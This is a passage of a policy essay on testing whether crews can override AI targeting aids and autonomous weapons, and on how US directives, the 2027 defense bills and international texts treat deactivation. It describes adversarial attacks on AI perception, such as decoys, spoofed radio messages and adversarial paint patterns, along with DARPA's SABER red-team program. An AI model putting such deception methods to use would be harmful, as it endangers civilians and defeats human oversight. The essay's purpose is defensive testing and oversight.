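The crew missed 6 errors but approved 8, so in two cases somebody noticed the error and the strike still went ahead. Perhaps the hold came too late, or a superior overruled the reviewer. Testers who counted only the errors noticed would overlook these two cases.

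Tsipursky, in The Gilmer Mirror, suggests documenting the time between spotting a problem and suspending the process. Testers know when they planted each error, so they can start the clock then. If the clock starts only when the crew spots the error, a crew that takes ten minutes to spot it and five seconds to suspend the process will score five seconds.

Recovery time matters because a crew that needs an hour to restart a system will hesitate to stop it. Recovery time also determines how much an enemy gains from each false stop it provokes.

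### A water tanker labeled as a launcher

Suppose a target-recommendation system was trained to recognize vehicles on footage with none of the water tankers that farmers use in the region where it is deployed. It labels a tanker a missile launcher, with a confidence score of 92%. Tsipursky proposes rehearsing this kind of case, with the team questioning the result, finding a second source and recording why it rejected the recommendation.

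In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They warn that a model can also do badly in surroundings its training data covered, if developers kept adjusting it to perform well at one test site. Testers therefore need recent pictures from the place where the unit will use the system.

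Each trial could be a 20-minute session with 20 recommendations, one of which targets a mislabeled civilian vehicle. Testers run 59 sessions across all shifts and vary the vehicle. To pass, the cell must stop all 59 wrong recommendations before the simulated order to fire, and refuse no more than 56 of the 1,121 valid ones (5%). It should also report the fault so that a technician can exclude that type of vehicle. If reviewers fail because the label was their only evidence, they need a better source of evidence, and more training won't help.

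### A link lost during an approval request

A loitering munition sends its operator a picture and asks for permission to attack. Then the link fails.

How the munition should respond depends on when the failure occurs. If no answer arrives, or an approval arrives after it has expired, the munition should not attack. But once it has accepted a valid approval and started its dive, nobody can call it back. Testing can't remove that risk, so designers should state it in advance and commanders should consider it when choosing where to use the weapon.

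Testers can run most of this scenario without a crew by connecting the munition's real radio and computer to a simulated flight. A script cuts the link at a different moment in each run. The munition passes if it never attacks without a valid, unexpired approval across all 2,995 runs. At 10 seconds each, the runs take a little over eight hours.

The crew is responsible for knowing what the munition will do. Tsipursky writes that a team should know which actions stop automatically and which require an authorized person's decision. Immediately after the link fails, testers can ask the operator whether the munition might still attack. The operator passes by answering correctly in all 59 trials.

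### Two sources corrupted together

An enemy puts a decoy launcher beside an inhabited farmhouse and broadcasts false radio messages about a missile unit there. The camera picture and the intercepted messages now agree, and both are misleading.

Nothing in those two sources will expose the deception, so failing the crew for believing them would only reward guesswork. If the crew has a third source, such as last month's pictures of the same field, and time to check it, testers can demand the same score as for the water tanker. Otherwise, they should test whether the unit can limit the damage. The commander's preset limits on area, duration and number of strikes should all hold.

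The test also covers recovery. Ten minutes into the exercise, a patrol reports by radio that the launcher is a decoy. By then the cell has ordered 12 strikes based on the same two sources, but no unit has fired. To pass, the cell must suspend all 12 strikes and receive confirmation from the firing units within 60 seconds. Within an hour, it must also list every earlier recommendation that relied on either source.

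Testers should also run the scene with a real launcher, in random order, and require the crew to approve at least nine in ten of those attacks. Otherwise the crew can pass by refusing everything.

### How many trials are enough

If an override works with probability *R* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it works *n* times in a row is *R*ⁿ. To claim 95% reliability with 95% confidence, testers need enough trials that an override no better than 95% would have at most a 5% chance of getting through without a failure:

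0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

So 59 trials without a failure are enough. A claim of 99% reliability needs 299, and a claim of 99.9% needs 2,995.

At 20 minutes each, the 59 crew sessions take about 20 hours, and 2,995 would take nearly 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks. Testers can therefore establish 99.9% reliability for a mechanism in a day, but will rarely be able to for people.

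Reliable crews will also often fail a test that allows no failures. A crew that catches 99% of errors has only a 55% chance of catching all the errors in 59 trials. Testers can allow one failure in 93 trials and still support the 95% claim, provided they choose this rule before they start. They shouldn't let a crew repeat the test until it passes, because a crew that catches only 95% of errors has a 39% chance of passing the 59-trial test at least once in ten attempts.

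The trials must also be independent. Fifty-nine sessions with one captain provide little evidence about the captain on the next shift, and 59 pictures of the same tanker are closer to one trial than to 59.

### How test ranges check their own off switch

US test ranges have long used a kind of off switch called a flight-termination system. It ends the flight of a missile, rocket or drone that goes astray, for example by destroying its motor or moving its control surfaces so that it can't glide. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) requires these systems to have a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence.

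Demonstrating 0.999 reliability by trials alone would take 2,995 successful terminations, many of which would destroy a vehicle. The ranges don't attempt this. The standard treats the requirement as met if the designer follows its design rules, tests the components thoroughly and tests the whole system before flight. The 0.999 is therefore mostly a judgment about good engineering, since each new system lacks a long record of stops.

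Under the rules, no single fault may disable the system, so designers duplicate most parts and give each chain its own power and wiring. The system must work even if the rest of the vehicle fails. Testers put components through more heating and cooling than they expect in flight, and feed simulated failures into the automatic circuits to check that they respond. The software may contain no hidden features, and independent reviewers must check it again after any change. Most ranges accept a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between the command and the termination.

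Designers of a military override could copy nearly all of this, including the division of authority. The range's safety staff control the switch and decide whether the system meets the standard, even if the vehicle's developer disagrees.

The reliability figure is harder to copy for military AI. It covers the equipment but not the safety officer, who relies on separate tracking to notice that a missile is off course. The standard tells ranges to allow for that officer's reaction time. It is also easy for a range to end a flight safely, because it can clear people from the area below. Above all, the range's equipment has to withstand heat, vibration and worn-out batteries, whereas a military override also has to withstand an adversary looking for its weak points.

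### An enemy who looks for the untested case

Testers can use trial statistics to predict how the system will perform in use only if they draw their cases from the same mix of situations it will meet there, and an enemy can change that mix.

Suppose one paint pattern in a million makes the software label a civilian truck as a launcher. If testers try 2,995 random patterns, they have about a 0.3% chance of including that one. The software is 99.9999% reliable across random patterns, but an enemy who finds the bad pattern can paint it on every truck in a town, and the software will mislabel them all. Testers can't estimate reliability against such an enemy from random trials, however many they run.

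The philosopher David Danks wrote in IEEE Spectrum that people can't easily predict when such an attack will work or how the system will respond, because the conditions for these attacks are so unintuitive. He said this makes the system's overall reliability hard to estimate.

A red team helps because it searches for weaknesses in the override as an enemy would. Finding one proves that it exists, but failing to find one shows only that those people, with their access, tools and time, did not succeed. A failed weekend attempt by outsiders without design documents gives little reassurance, and much less than three months of failed attempts by specialists with the source code and a captured drone. Even then, an enemy may have three years. A report that a system "passed red teaming" should therefore state who attacked it, for how long and with what access.

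Red teams are better at comparing an override before and after a repair. If a team needed two days and a cheap decoy to fool a crew before the repair, but six weeks and a stolen password afterwards, the repair was worth making. A second team should occasionally replace the first, since a crew can get used to one team's tricks.

### What SABER has tested so far

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is trying to build this skill through SABER, the program that Bastian presented. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), researchers had demonstrated attacks on AI mostly in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. The agency's program page, *SABER*, adds that the security risks of battlefield AI in operation "remain largely unknown".

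The program is meant to last 24 months. After four months of planning, a red team attacks a self-driving ground vehicle and then a drone, spending nine months and running four experiments on each. The team combines physical tricks, altered inputs, hacking and electronic warfare. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that testers had focused too much on the model, when an enemy can also attack the surroundings, the sensors and the data links.

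SABER scores the red team's effectiveness with a formula:

*R* = 1 / (θ₁*P* + θ₂*T* + θ₃*C*)

In the ground-vehicle exercise, *P* is the share of its normal speed that the vehicle keeps under attack. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, each scaled to a common range, and the three weights θ add up to one. A vehicle that averages 20 kilometers an hour normally and 8 under attack has a *P* of 0.4. If *T* and *C* are both 0.5 and the weights are equal, *R* is about 2.1. Halving the time needed to prepare the same attack raises *R* to about 2.6. The program's targets are a score 20% above the starting level by the third experiment and 40% above it by the fourth.

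Including time and cost is sensible, because an attack that takes a year and a lot of money worries a commander less than one that takes an afternoon. But none of the listed measures covers human override. The main measure for the drone is how often it completes its mission, and the exercise concerns drones that carry on without direct human control. The ground vehicle's average speed would also barely change if an attack sent it to the wrong place at full speed, which is the kind of failure an operator most needs to catch. SABER may show how easily an enemy can deceive such machines, but it would take a separate test to show whether a crew would notice.

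In February, Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported that DARPA had awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. No results from these tests appear to be public as of early December 2026.

Public evidence about crews using AI targeting aids is no better. The Army corps that used Maven showed how many staff the software can save. To show that its targeting cell could also override the software, testers would have to plant wrong targets and count how many the cell rejected. Even a good result might not hold in combat, since Simmons-Edler and colleagues list gaps between exercise and combat performance among the risks of such systems.

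### The Pentagon's shrinking test office

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, ought to check such tests. It oversees the testing of new American weapons in realistic conditions. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut by more than half, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Hegseth said some of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, and he expected to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

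GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff took on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) asks Congress to consider whether the office needs an explicit duty to oversee "middle tier" programs, a fast route for fielding new equipment. Without that duty, an AI weapon that takes this route could reach troops with little independent testing.

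A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) cites a news report of an 80% budget cut in 2025. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would separately cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The same article describes a Senate bill that would have the office test autonomous weapons against adaptive adversaries. Congress does not appear to have settled the 2027 cut. The Senate's version of the spending bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), was still a committee draft on November 15.

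Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office removed all its public reports from its website, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation in August. There is a case for keeping a red team's methods secret, because an enemy could copy them, but the Pentagon could still publish how many systems a red team tested and how many failed.

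### Testing during a war

A commander who is losing soldiers to drones today may reasonably refuse to wait 25 weeks for a system that could protect them. Delay also leads to deaths, and the enemy may have changed its methods by the time a long test ends.

A force can also take a middle course between full testing and none by deploying the system early with narrow permissions and widening them as evidence comes in. The test ranges already do something similar. They can waive a requirement for a limited time or number of flights when a program falls short of it, but the program has to submit a plan for meeting the requirement before the waiver expires.

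A target-recommendation system could first run for a few days while analysts compare its output with their own work and nobody acts on it. After a day of mechanism tests and 59 crew trials, the force could use it for fixed military targets far from homes, with a limit of 50 recommendations a day and a permission that expires after two weeks. The force could use it for targets near civilians only after a red team had attacked the system and the crew had passed new trials with such targets.

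The limit on numbers is worth a calculation. Fifty-nine clean trials are compatible with a crew that misses up to 5% of errors. If 2% of recommendations are wrong and the cell handles 480 a day, it could approve

480 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.48

wrong strikes a day, or about one every two days. At 50 a day, the figure falls to one every 20 days. That applies only to errors like the ones in the trials, and an enemy's deception could do worse.

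Combat is a realistic test, and some commanders will call it the best one, but it provides few cases. In 2003, the Patriots engaged only 11 targets in 30 days. Success in an empty desert is also poor evidence that the system will work in a town, so a force needs new trials each time it moves the system to a new kind of place.

Narrow permissions can also endanger troops, because the system can't protect them from anything it isn't allowed to engage. For a ship's gun, the first stage might allow automatic fire only at fast, low objects coming from the direction of the enemy's coast. The gun would need the crew's approval to fire at a missile from another direction, so the captain may decide to widen the permission and accept a greater risk of hitting a friendly aircraft. That can be the right decision if the ship is under heavy attack, but the wider permission should expire when the attack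 is over.

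## Checking the design against the rules in force

A captain can widen or narrow a gun's permissions only if its designers made those permissions adjustable, and rules influence what designers provide. A usable override needs suitable modes, evidence, time, a working link, clear authority and realistic tests. The main American and international texts differ greatly in how many of these they require, and some require little more than a way to stop the system.

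### The 2023 directive, clause by clause

The main American text is the Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that select targets automatically. It does not cover cyberweapons, mines, unarmed drones or software that isn't a weapon.

*Human judgment.* The directive requires designers to ensure that a weapon's commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't define "appropriate". For some autonomous weapons, three senior officials must verify before fielding that the controls, doctrine and training allow such judgment. Many defensive weapons are exempt from that review. A gun like the Phalanx is exempt if it defends a crewed ship against missiles and its operators can intervene.

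*Adaptive adversaries.* Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected against adversaries who adapt and take realistic countermeasures. This clause could help an override more than the clause on deactivation, because testers who take it seriously will jam the stop command and feed the crew false data. But the requirement concerns the weapon's performance, and the directive doesn't specifically require a test of whether the crew notices a deception. The directive makes one official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds but sets none itself, so a program could decide that 59 successful trials give "sufficient confidence" or insist on 2,995.

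The directive also accounts for the harm a false stop can do. Under its definition of "failure", minimizing failures does not mean reducing risk as far as possible "by never engaging targets". That is sensible for a ship under attack, but it leaves each program to decide how many false stops to accept.

*Time limits.* A weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and area that match its commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. This rule limits how long the weapon may act but doesn't guarantee the operator any time to think. A drone with a two-hour limit would comply even if each target appeared on the operator's screen only four seconds before impact.

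The definition of an operator-supervised weapon comes closer to a time requirement, because operators must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has failed. A developer who wants the exemption for defensive weapons should therefore have to show that a crew can notice, understand, decide and act in time. Developers of other autonomous weapons don't have to meet this definition.

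The directive requires clear procedures for trained operators to "activate and deactivate system functions". The plural "functions" would suit a control that turns off target recognition but leaves the cameras running, though a single switch for everything would probably comply too. The directive sets no maximum delay for the switch to take effect.

The display must also show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. This could have helped the Patriot crews of 2003, who readied their launchers without realizing that one would fire by itself. The requirement for "transparent feedback on system status" is less useful against bad data. A drone can correctly report that it is armed, connected and tracking an object labeled "launcher" when the object is a water tanker. Another clause calls for data sources that relevant personnel can understand and audit. That would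 help an investigator find an outdated record, but the directive doesn't require the operator to see the record's date or to have a second source.

The 2012 version barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from selecting new targets by itself if its communications link failed. The 2023 text has no separate clause for lost communications, but the same limit follows from its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon.

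For autonomous weapons, the directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure and leaves the response to the designers. The clause on time and area still applies, so a weapon that can't finish within its limits and can't reach its operator for input has to break off. But within those limits, it may go on attacking without contact. A commander who wants it to hold fire after 30 seconds without contact has to get that written into the weapon's requirements.

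*Updates and waivers.* After a weapon's first operational tests, programs must test further changes to make sure the changes haven't degraded "critical safety features". The directive doesn't list these features, but an override ought to count as one. Weapons that go through the senior review also need monitoring for changes in their surroundings, use and data inputs. This could detect a drone's move to a region with unfamiliar vehicles. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver clause doesn't mention the basic design requirements, so a weapon fielded this way would still need deactivation procedures, but the three officials would not have checked them.

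None of these clauses bans a weapon outright. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office oversaw the 2023 update, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

### How deactivation became part of "governable"

The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI. One of them, "governable," deals with stopping a system. This principle originated with the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, many from technology companies and universities. In October 2019 the board proposed that AI systems should be able to detect and avoid unintended harm, and should allow "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" if they showed unintended behavior, especially behavior that could escalate a conflict.

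The secretary of defense adopted the principles in February 2020 with different wording. The final version keeps disengagement and deactivation but drops "human or automated". An automatic cut-off could therefore satisfy it, even one that relies on the same corrupted data as the weapon it is meant to stop.

The stop applies to systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior", so someone or something first has to recognize the behavior as unintended. That is hard when a targeting system processes a false record as designed. The principle also calls for an ability to detect unintended consequences, which could mean anything from an error light to independent monitoring, depending on how strictly it is read.

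The principle can't mean that a person must be able to stop every weapon at every moment, because the directive accepts "fire and forget" missiles, which an operator may be unable to recall. The Pentagon adopted the principle for AI in general, so it also applies to a target-recommendation system, which most of the directive does not cover. Switching such a system off satisfies the principle's wording even if strikes based on its recommendations go ahead.

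### The memorandum of June 2026

The directive's wording may already be out of date. The presidential memorandum NSPM-11, issued June 5, 2026, set the 90-day deadline for updating the directive and requires yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline fell on September 3. A designer working from the 2023 clauses should first confirm that no later version has replaced them.

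The memorandum requires the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI while "maintaining rigorous oversight". Small Wars Journal reports that it doesn't specify who would carry out the oversight or what that would involve. Whether the instruction weakens human override depends on which barriers officials consider unnecessary. Duplicate forms are unnecessary, but some officials might also include weeks of red-team testing.

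Senator Ruben Gallego raised this problem a week later in a letter to the defense secretary. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment. According to the Office of Sen. Ruben Gallego, he also asked whether the department had assessed attempts by adversaries to cause or exploit incidents with autonomous weapons in order to undermine American basing and overflight rights. An enemy could do this by tricking a US drone into attacking an ally's trucks. The military damage might be small, but the ally might close its airfields.

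A revision could also extend the rules to more software. The CSIS paper argues that software which merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, software like Maven could come under the directive's requirements for testing, displays and deactivation. The Pentagon would need to define such software carefully, because software that only sorts satellite pictures for an analyst might not need the same review as software that sends coordinates to a gun.

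### The defense bills for fiscal 2027

Congress can turn Pentagon policy into law through the annual National Defense Authorization Act. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version for fiscal 2027 on June 10 by 18 votes to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The autonomy provisions draw on several proposals, including Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*.

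The Senate text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds a list of requirements for systems. According to Liang's summary, human operators must be able to supervise a system, and it must have methods for "intervention or termination". Because of the "or", a developer could argue that an off switch alone is enough.

The next item, fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, requires more than a way to stop the system. Manual control could be very useful for a drone with live video, but it may come too late to matter in a defense against ballistic missiles. For any system, it also depends on practiced operators, which the Air France 447 crew were not. Another section of the bill would have the Pentagon assess how using AI affects essential combat skills, which could show whether crews can still take over.

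Controllers must also receive adequate monitoring data. The summary doesn't mention a second source, so a detailed display that draws on one corrupted database might qualify. The system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. After a strike like the one on the school in Minab, investigators could use these records to find which entry led to the recommendation and how old it was.

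The bill would write into law the existing standard for testing against adaptive adversaries and make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that systems meet it. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Near misses are the most valuable addition, because a crew that catches an error in time can teach other crews to look for it. The repository would help only if people report these incidents, and the captain of the Lion Air flight before the fatal one did not fully report what had happened.

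The House committee's bill tells the Pentagon to update its own policy and consider many of the same issues, but Liang finds it less specific and more deferential. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both bills as efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The two views are compatible because ordering the Pentagon to revise a policy checks its power even when it chooses the wording.

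On July 14 the full Senate fell short of the 60 votes needed to move towards debating its committee's bill, with 50 in favor and 46 against (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House passed its own version on July 22. On December 8 the leaders of the Senate committee released a negotiated text based on both versions (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). But the headline of Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* indicates that the chambers had not settled everything.

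The bill was not yet law when its negotiators published it. Both chambers must pass the same text and the president must sign it, or Congress must override a veto. A program manager can use the Senate committee's list as a guide now but should check the enacted text before treating any item as an obligation.

The U.S. House of Representatives' print of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), released the same day, has a section on the availability of the test office's annual reports. The office removed its public reports from its website this year. Another section covers "operational autonomy requirements" for uncrewed surface vessels.

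### International texts

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 countries, not including China and Russia, have endorsed it. The declaration is not legally binding. Its wording on overrides resembles the Pentagon's "governable" principle. It says states should have safeguards against failures, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system. Deactivation appears only as an example, so the declaration is weaker than the Pentagon's principle on this point. It is more explicit about training than the 2023 directive, since it asks states to reduce the risk of automation bias.

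The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, went much further in its 2021 position. It called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects people can't adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the type of target, duration, area, number of attacks and situations of use. It also called for effective human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation. An off switch that works only after impact would fail the timeliness requirement. The position is a non-binding recommendation to governments.

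Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where agreement requires consensus. In 2019 they agreed on 11 guiding principles, one of which is to consider safeguards against hacking and spoofed data when developing a weapon. The expert group's 2023 report added limits on targets, duration, area and scale that states should apply when necessary. These limits can work without a radio link, so they are useful against jamming.

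The group was to propose elements of a possible agreement before the convention's review conference in November 2026. No new protocol from that conference could be in force yet, because a protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it. It binds only the states that accept it.

China's position depends heavily on whether anyone can stop the weapon. A 2018 Chinese paper lists five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon, one of which is that nobody can terminate it after it starts. In a 2022 paper, China proposed banning "unacceptable" weapons with these characteristics, while accepting autonomous weapons that people can suspend at any time. If a weapon has to meet all five criteria to be unacceptable, adding any working off switch would take it outside the ban. But taken literally, "at any time" is a demanding standard, because nobody can suspend a shell or a munition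 in the last second of its dive.

The United States has preferred the phrase "appropriate human judgment" to "human control" and has resisted a new treaty. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it argued that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. It has agreed with China on one narrow point. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's bill would go further by forbidding the US military to use autonomous systems or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

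### Rules against needs

The table compares these texts with what an override needs. A dash means the text contains no specific requirement. The Senate row is based on Liang's summary. The House committee's bill has no row because it leaves the details to the Pentagon.

| Text | Modes | Evidence | Time | Link | Authority | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 | Deactivate functions | System status, auditable data | Limits on engagements; timely stop for operator-supervised weapons | Minimize failures from jamming | Senior approval of some weapons; no rule on deputies | Adaptive adversaries |
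| "Governable" principle, 2020 | Disengage or deactivate | Detect unintended consequences | — | — | — | — |
| Senate committee bill, 2026 (proposal) | Intervene or terminate; manual control | Monitoring data and records | — | — | Human supervision and responsibility | Adaptive adversaries; incident repository |
| Political Declaration, 2023 (not binding) | Disengage or deactivate, as examples | Auditable methods and data | — | — | Senior oversight of high-risk uses | Throughout a system's life |
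| Red Cross position, 2021 (not binding) | Intervene and deactivate | Effective supervision | Timely intervention; limits on duration | — | — | — |
| Chinese paper, 2022 (not binding) | Suspend | — | At any time | — | — | — |

The "governable" principle and the Chinese paper come closest to requiring only that a stop exists. The Political Declaration goes no further on intervention, though it has separate provisions on testing and training. The 2023 directive requires much more of the weapon as a whole, but a developer could meet its deactivation clause with one switch and a page of instructions.

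A loitering munition might have a stop button that takes 12 seconds to work when there is interference, and a final dive that lasts 8 seconds. The manual explains the button, and the screen correctly shows that the weapon is armed. This design would satisfy the deactivation clause and arguably the "governable" principle, but it would fail the Red Cross standard of timely intervention. Under the directive's testing clause, the result would depend on whether the testers included interference and counted a late stop as a failure.

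### How specific should the rules be?

There are good reasons for flexible wording. A law that gave every operator 30 seconds to decide would leave a ship undefended against a low-flying missile that gives the crew only 15 seconds. A law that required manual control of every weapon might rule out automatic defense against ballistic missiles. Exact public rules could also help an enemy. If every drone had to return after 30 seconds without contact, an enemy would know how long to jam it.

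People who want firmer rules worry about who interprets the flexible ones. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Georgia, told Small Wars Journal that Pentagon directives "can be reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised" without approval from Congress. Tsotniashvili added that putting the directive into law is necessary but could still preserve "the appearance of human control while the substance of it continues to erode". That could easily happen if Congress enacted only the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", because an officer who spends 20 seconds on each target could still claim to meet that standard.

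Military rules can include numerical requirements, such as those in the standard for flight-termination systems on American test ranges. But those figures apply to equipment with a narrow function, and no single figure would suit both a gun crew and a headquarters.

A better compromise would be for the law to set the questions and for each program to answer them before testing begins. A program would have to state how long its operators have to intervene, what share of planted errors they must stop, who may order a hold, and what the weapon does after losing contact. It could keep the answers secret from the enemy but would have to give them to independent testers and Congress. The Phalanx and a targeting cell could then have very different limits under the same law.

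Programs would be tempted to choose numbers they could easily meet, so someone outside the program would have to approve them. The obvious candidate is the operational test office, but it has lost more than half its staff.
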